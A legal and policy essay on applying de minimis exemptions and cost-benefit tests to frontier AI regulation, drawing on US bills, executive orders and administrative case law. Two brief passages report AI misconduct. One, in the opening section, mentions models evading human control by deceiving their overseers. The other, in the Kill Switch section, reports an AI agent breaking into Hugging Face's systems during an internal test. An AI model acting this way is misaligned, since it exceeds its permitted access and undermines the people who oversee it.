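# De minimis exemptions and cost-benefit tests in the regulation of frontier AI

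## What it means to match AI regulation to risk

De minimis exemptions and cost-benefit requirements both limit how much a government regulates. A de minimis exemption releases someone from a legal duty because applying it would achieve little or nothing. The name comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A cost-benefit requirement makes a regulator weigh a rule's costs against its benefits and, in its strict versions, adopt the rule only if the benefits justify the costs. American agencies have worked with both for decades, on matters such as food additives and workplace chemicals. Lawmakers now have to decide whether they suit artificial intelligence (AI), where most products pose little danger but a few might help someone kill a great many people.

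### Frontier models and the harms regulators fear

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers train it on a huge and varied body of text, computer code and often images, so that one model can write, program, translate and plan. Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, because a developer can measure that before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill now before Congress, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

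Regulators use computation as a stand-in for danger, which is what they care about. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early white paper, defines frontier models by their potential danger, as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include models that let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, give an attacker unprecedented means of breaking into computer systems, mass-produce personally tailored disinformation, or evade human control by deceiving the people in charge of them.

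The white paper judged that the models on offer in 2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities. That judgment is out of date for cyberattacks. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the developer Anthropic limited the release of its model Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could find and exploit security holes in software, and the announcement alarmed federal officials. Some observers doubted that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. But Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, pointed out that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft took the danger seriously enough to join an effort to patch the holes, and that the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in bank leaders to discuss it.

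Most uses of AI come nowhere near enabling a catastrophic attack. That would take a system that can do something very few people can do, and software that sorts receipts or recommends videos cannot. Such software can still hurt someone, by getting a tax return wrong or leaking a customer's data, but these injuries are familiar and the law already has remedies for them.

Size is an imperfect guide to danger, though. Anderljung and colleagues describe a narrow drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The white paper leaves such narrow models to more targeted laws. A harmless use also doesn't make a model harmless, since one person may ask a frontier model for a soup recipe and another may ask the same model for help attacking a water plant. Exempting low-risk uses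 is therefore different from exempting low-risk models, and lawmakers who do the first may not intend the second.

### Three invented systems

A firm with a dozen employees might sell a bookkeeping assistant to cafés and small shops. The product uses a small model to draft tax entries from photographs of receipts, and a mistake could cost a customer a tax penalty.

A second case for comparison is a frontier model that a large developer offers to the public through a chat application and a paid API that other companies build into their products. Millions of people use it. The developer can set rules and install safeguards, but it cannot know in advance who will ask for what.

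A developer may keep a frontier model unreleased while its employees use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model.

All of these are cases of deployment, if the word means putting an AI system to use, whether for the public, for customers or only inside the company that built it. Legislators sometimes use it more narrowly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that this applies only to systems they offer to third parties, so the internal model would be excluded. That is awkward because two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that breach began in an internal test of a model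 OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk," as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Whether, whom and how much

The usual way to compare such different systems is by expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bookkeeping assistant has one chance in 100 each year of causing a given customer a $5,000 penalty. The expected harm is $50 per customer per year. Suppose also that the public frontier model has one chance in 10,000 each year of enabling an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. Its expected harm is $100 million a year, even though almost every year would pass without such an attack. A risk can be large even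 when its probability is small, so a filter based only on probability can exclude the cases that matter most.

Matching regulation to risk requires a government to decide three things: whether to regulate a risk at all, whom to cover if it does, and how much to require of them. It can get one right and another badly wrong. A legislature might have good reason to regulate AI-assisted cyberattacks but write a law so broad that it covers every firm with a language model in its product, including bookkeeping firms. Or it might cover the right handful of companies but require only that they publish a page on their websites.

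A cost-benefit requirement mainly affects whether to regulate and how much to require. Suppose a testing rule would cost the developer of the public model $20 million a year and halve the chance of the attack. Expected harm would fall by $50 million, so the rule passes. If a further round of tests would cost another $40 million and remove a tenth of the remaining risk, it would reduce expected harm by only $5 million, so the extra round fails.

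A de minimis exemption mainly determines whom a rule covers. Regulators take the rule as given and consider whether applying it to a particular party would accomplish anything. For example, testing whether an AI bookkeeping assistant can design a pathogen would cost its developer money and reveal nothing useful, so an exemption makes sense. But the exemption doesn't help regulators decide whether the testing rule is a good idea for anyone else, or how demanding the tests should be.

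De minimis exemptions and cost-benefit tests overlap somewhat. Each additional company under a rule adds to the rule's cost, so cost-benefit analysis also bears on which companies to cover, and an agency that finds a whole class of risks trivial may decline to regulate it. Keeping the two separate is still useful because their mistakes have different consequences. If a regulator sets a requirement too low, it still oversees the company and can correct the mistake. But an exempt company may file no reports and undergo no tests, so the regulator may never learn that the exemption was a mistake.

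The pending bills answer all three questions at once, which is part of why people confuse the questions. The FRONTIER Act targets catastrophic risk, uses training computation to decide coverage, and varies its requirements with the size of the developer. Those requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Kill Switch Act bases coverage on money instead. The computing used to train the system must cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the final text matches Broadband Breakfast's description, a new frontier model would be exempt in its first months on sale because it earned nothing the year before. The revenue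 test may be a fair guide to who can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do on the day of its release.

### From statute to courtroom

In the United States, several institutions share these decisions. Congress passes a statute and the president signs it. The statute typically states a general duty and requires an agency to supply the details. The agency drafts a rule, and if the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, reviews the agency's estimate of costs and benefits under executive orders. The agency then publishes the proposed rule and takes written comments from the public, and it must respond to the important ones. After revisions and another White House review, the agency issues a final rule, which binds companies much as a statute does.

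A company or advocacy group that the rule injures can then sue. The court asks whether the statute allowed the rule, whether the agency followed the required procedure, and whether it gave adequate reasons. If the rule fails, the court sends it back to the agency or strikes it down.

Under the Kill Switch Act, Congress would decide who is covered and set the maximum penalties, which reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Department of Homeland Security would define what counts as a reliable ability to shut a system down. It would have 90 days after enactment to issue its rules, though rulemaking often takes a year or more. A developer that found the rules excessive could argue in court that the department had ignored their cost. A start-up with a large but evidently harmless model might ask for an exemption that the statute doesn't mention. Congress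 can write a cost-benefit test or a de minimis exemption into the statute, the agency can adopt one, the White House can press for one, and a court can read one into a statute that doesn't mention it.

### Federal policy in late 2026

Very little of that regulatory process has been applied to frontier AI so far. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, and federal policy consists of executive orders, voluntary commitments and pressure on individual companies.

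The most detailed order, dated June 2, asks developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that federal agencies are to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The threshold therefore depends on what a model can do, not on the computation behind it. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. An administration official has since described the framework as final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

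That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls such action "presidential regulation," a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Officials who act by negotiation also need not publish a threshold or an estimate of costs, which leaves little room for a de minimis exemption or a cost-benefit test.

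On September 29 President Trump and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence," according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The signatories promised internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) printed the commitments and fairly observed that they contain no standards for an auditor to apply. On December 3 the companies agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of the year and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials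 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a new task force on the subject, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in October.

The administration has tried to hold back state AI laws through an executive order in December 2025, a legislative framework in March and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stressed that none of these is a statute. Several states have gone ahead with frontier laws with their own thresholds.

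Congress may soon change how AI is regulated. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A much blunter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

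### The case for screening, and the worry about it

The costs of regulation fall hardest on those least able to afford them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state requirements would be particularly burdensome for small businesses and could drive some services out of some states. This is plausible for the bookkeeping firm. The CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 deserves less trust, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's own economist assumed. The estimate also concerns the removal of state laws in general, so it is of little use for judging what an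 exemption for low-risk systems would save.

The argument from innovation does not depend on the number. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, credits America's success in software and the internet to light regulation, and he doubts that any single licensing body could handle the range of risks of a general-purpose technology.

His doubt leads to what is probably the best reason for screening: regulators have limited time and few experts. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to ask whether changes in staff and leadership have weakened the federal center that evaluates AI models. If that center had to review bookkeeping software, it would have less time for models that might help someone attack a power grid, so on this view exempting trivial risks improves safety.

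A screen might exempt the one model that turns out to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons to expect this with frontier AI in particular: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread quickly. Withdrawing an exemption has little effect if the developer has already posted the model for anyone to download.

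The invented figures show how much the result of a cost-benefit test can depend on the probability chosen. If the chance of the trillion-dollar attack is one in a million and not one in 10,000, expected harm drops to $1 million a year, and the testing rule costs $20 million to save only $500,000. Nobody can say with confidence which probability is closer to correct. A regulator who overestimates the risk wastes some of a rich company's money and perhaps delays a useful product, while underestimating it may allow a catastrophe.

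This problem gets worse over time. At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year bar on state AI rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The same objection could be made to an exemption that a regulator leaves unchanged for three years.

Even so, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Ball thinks that Mythos has made pure laissez-faire untenable, and he wants the government to require openness about the gravest risks and private organizations to verify developers' claims. Anderljung and colleagues warn against overregulation and would keep the strictest standards for frontier models, though they are willing to consider licenses, which Ball rejects. Presumably neither would put much effort into regulating the bookkeeping assistant. They disagree about how much to ask of the public frontier model before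 anyone has shown that it is dangerous. That question is harder still for the internal model, because outsiders may not know that it exists.

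## De minimis exemptions in American administrative law

Since the 1970s, American judges have been deciding, mostly in disputes over chemicals, whether an agency may excuse a harmless start-up from a statute that contains no exemption. They have given agencies more freedom than the wording of a statute might suggest, but how much depends heavily on the statute.

### Sunstein's default principles

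The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the most ambitious account of these cases in *Cost-Benefit Default Principles* (2001). He argued that federal courts had developed, almost unnoticed, a set of presumptions for reading regulatory statutes, which he called cost-benefit default principles. These principles settle what a statute means where Congress has left it unclear, and Congress can override them by writing something different.

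The mildest principle lets an agency exempt trivial risks. An agency may also consider new dangers that its own rule would create. Strict fuel-economy standards, for example, can push manufacturers toward smaller cars that protect passengers less well. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether heavy obligations on public chat applications would drive users to downloadable models with no safeguards. An agency may also consider whether companies can comply and what compliance would cost them. The most demanding principle lets it weigh costs against benefits to decide how strict the rule should be.

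Sunstein defends the principles because they give "rationality and sense the benefit of the doubt." Congress writes in general terms and cannot foresee every product its statutes will cover. When a statute leaves a gap, a judge has to assume something about what legislators wanted, and it is charitable to assume that they did not want people to spend money for nothing. This defense is strongest for trivial risks, since hardly anyone favors useless work. It is weaker for full cost-benefit balancing, because legislators sometimes choose to protect health at a cost economists would call excessive.

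Most of the decisions that Sunstein collected told agencies what they *may* do. He wanted courts to treat the principles as ordinarily mandatory, so that an agency would have to exempt a trivial risk unless it had one of certain recognized reasons for refusing. *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite* (2004), a critical review of two of his books by the legal scholar Amy Sinden, calls the mandatory version the more "aggressive" one. If exemptions are optional, the agency can refuse to exempt the start-up, which will probably lose in court. If the agency must exempt trivial risks, the start-up can sue and ask a judge to find that its model poses one.

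### When a gain is trivial

*Cost-Benefit Default Principles* opens with several quotations from judges. The first comes from *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules. In 1977, Congress had amended the Clean Air Act to protect areas where the air was still clean, requiring large new industrial plants there to get a permit before construction. Although the statute contained no such exemption, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excused plants from parts of the permit review if their emissions, after pollution controls, would be under 50 tons a year.

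The court accepted that agencies usually have some power to make such exemptions. It reasoned that judges should hesitate to apply a statute so literally that people must make pointless efforts, and that unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid," an agency may exempt cases in which regulation would bring "a gain of trivial or no value." The agency must prove that the gain would be trivial or nonexistent.

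The court then distinguished de minimis exemptions from cost-benefit balancing. An agency cannot use the implied power to exempt when a rule has benefits but the agency thinks they cost too much. To weigh costs, the agency must find authority in the particular statute, its aims and its history.

The bookkeeping firm is an easy case for exemption, since a test for dangerous biological knowledge would find nothing in its product. Suppose, with invented figures, that the same test costs the developer of a more capable model $5 million a year and reduces expected harm by $3 million a year. The rule fails a cost-benefit test for that developer by $2 million. But $3 million of avoided harm is not trivial, so the agency has no implied power to exempt the developer. An agency deciding on a de minimis exemption looks at the size of the benefit, and it needs to compare the benefit with the cost only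 if the statute allows balancing. The court conceded that the difference was "one of degree," and it gave no figure at which a gain stops being trivial.

The court objected to the EPA's 50-ton exemption because it went beyond the one Congress had written. Congress's exemption covered only modifications to existing plants, and only the review of their effects on air quality. The EPA had extended it to new plants and to the review of their pollution controls. The court told the agency that, after the case went back, it would have to justify any exemption by showing that the situation was truly de minimis or one of administrative necessity. This could matter for AI because bills such as the FRONTIER Act set their own thresholds for coverage. A judge may reason that Congress has already decided who is too small or too safe to regulate, and has left the agency no room to exempt anyone else.

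Administrative necessity is a separate ground for an exemption and is hard to establish. An agency short of experts would have to rely on it, because a shortage of staff does not make a risk trivial. In *Alabama Power*, the judges treated the EPA as predicting that it could not cope before it had tried, and said that an agency in that position carries an especially heavy burden. They cited an earlier case in which the EPA had wanted to exempt whole categories of polluted runoff from its permit system because it feared millions of applications. The court in that case had refused, since the agency could issue general permits that covered many sources at once. An AI agency facing thousands of bookkeeping tools might likewise have to publish one short set of conditions for all of them.

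Judge Leventhal (1979) had considered the same idea that year in *Monsanto Company, Petitioner, v. Donald Kennedy*, reviewing a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ban on drink bottles made with acrylonitrile. A little of the chemical fails to bond when the plastic forms and can seep into the drink. The FDA had at first allowed seepage of up to 300 parts per billion. Two years later, after animal tests showed harmful effects, it withdrew approval for every such bottle.

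By then the manufacturers had a much cleaner bottle, and a test that could detect 10 parts per billion found no acrylonitrile in the liquid. The FDA banned the bottle anyway, extrapolating from bottles that leaked more. It also seemed to rely on the physical principle that any two substances in contact will mix to some extent. If that principle were enough, a single molecule would make packaging a "food additive," the legal category that needs proof of safety before sale.

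Leventhal rejected that shortcut. The FDA had to find with fair confidence that more than an insignificant amount of a substance got into the food, and it could decline to treat the substance as an additive if the amount was too small to raise any health concern. He accepted the agency's projection for the bottle it had tested but sent the case back for the agency to reconsider, partly because scientists could now detect a tenth of a part per billion. Monsanto's expert claimed that if the plastic contained very little residue, none of it would escape.

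The instruments had become a hundred times more sensitive in about two years. When an agency exempts something because nobody can detect a problem, it may be relying on a limit of its equipment. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are surely no more settled than tests for acrylonitrile were in 1977. Better tests can also favor the company, as Monsanto hoped they would.

Leventhal also made it easier for the FDA to apply the law than to grant an exemption. The agency must give its reasons for exempting a substance that fits the literal definition, but to apply the definition it need only find that the substance fits. A company therefore has no clear right to an exemption under *Monsanto*, even though the FDA has the power to grant one.

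### Statutes that leave no room

Congress can take away an agency's power to ignore trivial risks, and it did so for some chemicals that cause cancer. The Delaney Clause appeared in several provisions on food and color additives. The version for color additives barred the FDA from approving any that were found to cause cancer in people or animals.

The FDA approved two cosmetic dyes despite such findings because it calculated that the danger to users was tiny. It put the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in nine million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. At the second figure, the expected number of cancers would have been less than one even if everyone on Earth had used the dye for life. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the judges agreed that the risks were trivial but reluctantly ruled against the FDA because they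 concluded that Congress had meant the ban to be absolute.

A petition then asked the Supreme Court whether a dye that poses only a de minimis risk of cancer is "unsafe" under the statute (Department of Justice, *Brief For The Federal Respondents In Opposition*, 1988). The government had lost the case defending its approval of the dyes, but it opposed further review, and the Court left the ruling in place.

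The EPA had allowed traces of four pesticides in processed food because it judged the cancer risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, struck this down. The court held that once the agency had found that a pesticide caused cancer, the Delaney Clause for food additives did not let it consider how small the risk was.

Neither case contradicts *Alabama Power*, which made an exception for rigid statutes, but both show the drawbacks of rigidity. The Delaney Clause directed officials to one kind of harm and made the size of the risk irrelevant, so a dye with a negligible cancer risk was illegal while a dye with a larger risk of some other injury might not be. The agency could not change the statute itself, but Congress changed the rule for pesticides four years after *Les v. Reilly*. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 took pesticide residues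 out of the clause and required instead a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

### When a risk is significant enough to regulate

A significant-risk requirement applies earlier than a de minimis exemption, because the agency may not impose a duty until it has found that the risk is large enough. The leading case is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision.

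Benzene causes leukemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It had not calculated how many lives this would save. Its policy was that no level of exposure to a carcinogen could be presumed safe, so it chose the lowest level that industry could feasibly achieve.

The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit. Four justices, in an opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens, relied on the statute's definition of a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment." They reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk, so OSHA first had to find that the existing level of benzene posed a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it.

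Stevens illustrated the idea with two risks. If the odds were one in a billion that a person would die of cancer from taking a drink of chlorinated water, nobody could call the risk significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapor containing benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well want to reduce the risk. Lawyers often quote these figures together, but the first is the risk from a single drink, while the second is the risk from repeated exposure. Someone who takes five drinks of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks, so a risk of one in a billion per drink adds up to a lifetime risk of roughly one in 8,000.

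The same mistake would be serious with AI, so an agency has to specify the unit of risk, such as per request or per day, before it can call the risk trivial. If a public model had a one-in-a-billion chance of giving decisive help to an attacker each time it answered a request, and it answered a billion requests a day, it would be expected to help about one attacker a day.

OSHA bore the burden of proving that a significant risk from benzene was at least more likely than not. Stevens eased this burden considerably by allowing OSHA to act without anything close to scientific certainty and to make cautious assumptions that risked too much protection, so long as reputable scientific opinion supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four dissenters, objected that the statute contained no such requirement and that it would keep OSHA from acting when scientists could not yet quantify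 a danger. In 1987, after a full risk assessment, OSHA again adopted the limit of one part per million, but workers had by then spent seven more years under the old limit.

Under *Alabama Power*, an agency that wants to exempt someone from a rule must prove that the risk is trivial. Under this decision, an agency that wants to regulate at all under a statute like OSHA's must prove that the risk is significant. If nobody can measure the danger, the agency may be unable to prove either. Whether it can regulate then depends on which finding Congress required, so a legislator who cares about frontier AI should worry more about that choice than about the exact words for the harm.

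*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) gives agencies another way to handle such a danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the environmental effects of each reactor, including those of its waste, before licensing it. To avoid repeating the same argument in every case, the commission told its licensing boards to assume that waste sealed in a permanent underground repository would release nothing into the environment. It admitted that this was uncertain, and no such repository existed.

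The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and judged it too small to change the decision on any particular reactor. It had also made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, for instance that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the repository. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

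The case gives agencies only limited permission to treat a small risk as zero. The law at issue required officials to consider environmental effects before acting, not to achieve any particular level of safety, and the zero was one entry in a larger table of estimates. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the appeals court in Washington was much stricter about a later finding on the storage of spent fuel. The commission had dismissed fires in cooling pools as unlikely without examining how bad they would be, and the court required it to consider both the likelihood and the severity. An AI agency that assumed a model would never assist in an attack would be in a similar position. It could probably defend the assumption if it explained the uncertainty and showed that a nonzero figure would not change its decision. But if the possible loss were a trillion dollars, even a very small probability might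 change the decision.

### How much the cases prove

The most modest part of Sunstein's claim is that the appeals court in *Alabama Power* and *Monsanto* adopted a general presumption that lets agencies ignore trivial risks. Sinden finds this credible because the judges went beyond what the statutes seemed to authorize. She disagrees with his reading of Benzene as a default principle that *requires* agencies to ignore such risks.

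Sinden objects that Stevens was interpreting one word, "safe," in one statute. Only three other justices joined that reading. The fifth vote came from Justice William Rehnquist, who found the statute unclear and thought Congress had left OSHA a decision that Congress should have made itself. A year later, in the Cotton Dust case, the Court decided that the same statute did not require OSHA to balance costs against benefits, and remarked that Congress says so clearly when it wants an agency to do this. Sinden thinks this looks like the reverse of a cost-benefit default principle. She says much the same of *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), in which the Court refused to read permission to consider costs into part of the Clean Air Act.

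Sinden also explains several of Sunstein's cases without any new principle. The EPA once gave companies that burned hazardous waste three years to install better equipment, but only two years if they planned to stop burning it. The companies that stopped would ship their waste to commercial incinerators, which could keep running under the old standards for another year, so the early deadline would not make the air cleaner. The appeals court struck down the schedule. Sunstein reads the case as evidence that a rule must produce some benefit. Sinden points out that the EPA had claimed a benefit, offered no evidence for it, and apparently conceded at oral argument that there was none. Courts routinely reject agency decisions for failures of that kind.

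Sunstein's best reply starts from the fact, which Sinden herself acknowledges, that the four dissenters in Benzene thought the reading of "safe" was a pretext. If they were right about the text, something else must explain the result. Stevens expressed a worry that applies to regulation in general when he wrote that without a finding of significant risk OSHA could "impose enormous costs that might produce little, if any, discernible benefit." Sunstein can add that the Cotton Dust case left the significant-risk requirement in place and refused only the further step of balancing. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court made an agency consider costs under a statute that called for "appropriate" regulation.

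The reply successfully defends the idea that judges dislike pointless rules, but it does not establish that every agency must exempt trivial risks under every unclear statute. A more recent employment case, *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), points the other way. The Supreme Court did not require a police officer to show that a forced transfer had done her "significant" harm, because Congress had not put that word in the statute. Discrimination law differs greatly from risk regulation, but the justices' reluctance to add a significance test would count against a company that wanted one added to an AI law. Sinden has the stronger argument about what agencies *must* do, and she and Sunstein hardly disagree about what they *may* do.

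### After *Loper Bright*

Both wrote when courts gave agencies more room to interpret statutes. Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

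The power to ignore trivial risks should survive this. *Alabama Power* and *Monsanto* came five years before *Chevron* and rest on the judges' own view of what Congress normally intends. The Supreme Court has also endorsed the underlying idea. In *Wisconsin Department of Revenue v. William Wrigley* (1992), a tax case, it treated the maxim about trifles as part of the legal background that Congress is presumed to accept unless a statute indicates otherwise. Wrigley lost because its business in Wisconsin was more than trivial.

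Courts no longer give agencies the benefit of the doubt on the first question in any such case, which is whether the statute allows exemptions at all. An AI agency that wanted to excuse small developers under an ambiguous law could once have argued that its reading was reasonable. Now it has to persuade the judge that its reading is the best one. An agency that insists on regulating harmless systems has to do the same.

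Whether a particular risk is trivial is more a matter of fact and judgment, on which courts still give agencies considerable deference. Even in *Loper Bright*, the Court recognized that Congress can leave a decision to an agency, for example by using flexible words like "reasonable," and that judges should then check that the agency stays within its limits and reasons sensibly. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway, the Court drew on *Baltimore Gas* to stress that such judgments deserve substantial deference. A well-explained finding that a class of AI systems poses no meaningful danger would therefore have a good chance of being upheld, if the statute permits the exemption.

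Courts can reject a de minimis finding that an agency has poorly explained, and one did so even when *Chevron* still required deference to agencies. Two federal laws require facilities to report large releases of hazardous substances, and the EPA excused most farms from reporting the ammonia and hydrogen sulfide that animal waste gives off. It argued that the reports were useless because officials would almost never respond to them. In *Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. It noted that manure pits can release dangerous amounts of gas when farmers stir them, and that reports could help local officials trace the source of fumes after a complaint. Because the reports had some benefit, the EPA could not use its de minimis power to exempt the farms. The next year, Congress exempted farms from reporting these emissions under one of the two laws.

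That decision is probably the closest precedent for a dispute over AI incident reports. A developer may argue, usually correctly, that its report would prompt no action. But the report is still useful if it helps an official notice a pattern, and that benefit is easy to overlook when considering a single company.

### Two imagined AI statutes

Suppose Congress considers two bills. The Any Risk Act would forbid a developer to deploy a model that poses "any catastrophic risk" until an agency has approved its safeguards. The Reasonable Risk Act would let the agency order safeguards when a model poses an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. Both bills have the same list of catastrophes, and neither mentions exemptions.

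The bookkeeping assistant should fall outside both. It cannot do anything that would help an attacker, so it poses no risk that would need a de minimis exemption. Someone could object under the Any Risk Act that almost any software might contribute to a disaster through a long enough chain of events, but under *Monsanto* an agency need not treat a purely theoretical possibility as a finding.

A start-up's model that gives slight but measurable help to someone making a pathogen would be harder to exempt. Under the Any Risk Act, it resembles Orange No. 17 because the agency has found the forbidden property and the statute appears to make the amount irrelevant. A court might still allow an exemption, since the word "any" does not by itself prove that Congress wanted a rule as rigid as the Delaney Clause. The judges would look at the rest of the statute and its history. If Congress had debated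 an exemption for minor risks and voted it down, the start-up would almost certainly lose.

Even if the court allowed exemptions, the agency would have to decide what "trivial" means for a catastrophe. In the dye cases each unit of harm was one person's cancer, so officials could judge the risk almost entirely by its probability. A single AI-assisted attack could kill thousands. If an attack that does $1 trillion of damage has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $1,000 a year, which most people would call trivial. At one in a million, the probability that once looked safe for a dye, the expected cost is $1 million a year. Under *Alabama Power*, the agency would bear the burden of defending its estimates of both the probability and the damage. It could hardly do that for the public frontier model while the probability is so uncertain, so the model stays covered.

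Under the Reasonable Risk Act, the agency would not need an implied exemption for the start-up, because it could find the start-up's slight risk reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, a flexible word like "reasonable" is also the kind most likely to leave the agency some discretion. But "unreasonable" can mean very different things. The Toxic Substances Control Act uses the phrase "unreasonable risk," and Sinden describes the original version as the standard example of a statute that requires cost-benefit analysis. In 2016 Congress amended the Act and told the EPA to decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering costs. An AI bill that uses the word should state which meaning applies.

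The public frontier model would be harder to regulate under this second bill. If judges followed Benzene, the agency would have to show that the risk was probably significant before ordering any safeguards. The agency could make cautious assumptions and cite experts who take the danger seriously, but its opponents would cite other experts. If the evidence supported a chance of attack anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in a million a year, the developer would argue for the low end and say the agency had not proved its case. A court might let the agency choose the high end, as Stevens's opinion allows when reputable scientists support the choice, or it might send the rule back for better evidence, which took OSHA seven years after Benzene.

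Under the Reasonable Risk Act, the agency would need evidence about the internal model before it could regulate, and the developer would hold nearly all of that evidence. If the duty to report applied only after a finding of unreasonable risk, the agency might never learn enough to make the finding, however it read "unreasonable". Under the Any Risk Act, the developer would have to report without such a finding, assuming that "deploy" includes use inside the company. A drafter who prefers the Reasonable Risk Act could solve the problem by requiring every developer of a frontier model to report and requiring a finding of unreasonable risk only for the costlier duties. *Waterkeeper* suggests that the agency would then have difficulty excusing any developer on the ground that its reports would be useless.

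## When a risk is small enough to ignore

The judges in *Alabama Power* gave no figure for what counts as a trivial gain, and the two risks that Stevens used as examples in the Benzene case differ by a factor of a million. An agency regulating AI would have to decide what to measure and then choose a threshold between them.

### Probability, expected harm and worst-case severity

A cut-off on probability exempts an activity if harm is unlikely enough, however bad the harm would be. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) attributes this definition of de minimis risks to the philosopher Martin Peterson and mentions a rival definition based on expected harm. A regulator could also look only at severity, and exempt any activity that would do little damage even in the worst case.

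Suppose the regulator sets the probability cut-off at one in 1,000 a year, the expected-harm cut-off at $1 million a year, and the severity cut-off at $100 million for the worst single event. The bookkeeping firm has 2,000 customers, each with one chance in 100 of a $5,000 penalty. About 20 of them will be penalized every year, so the probability of harm is far above the cut-off. But the product's expected harm is only $100,000 a year and its worst mistake costs $5,000, so the other two cut-offs exempt it. The public frontier model has one chance in 10,000 of enabling a trillion-dollar attack, so only the probability cut-off exempts it. A regulator that used only that cut-off would supervise the bookkeeping product and exempt the frontier model.

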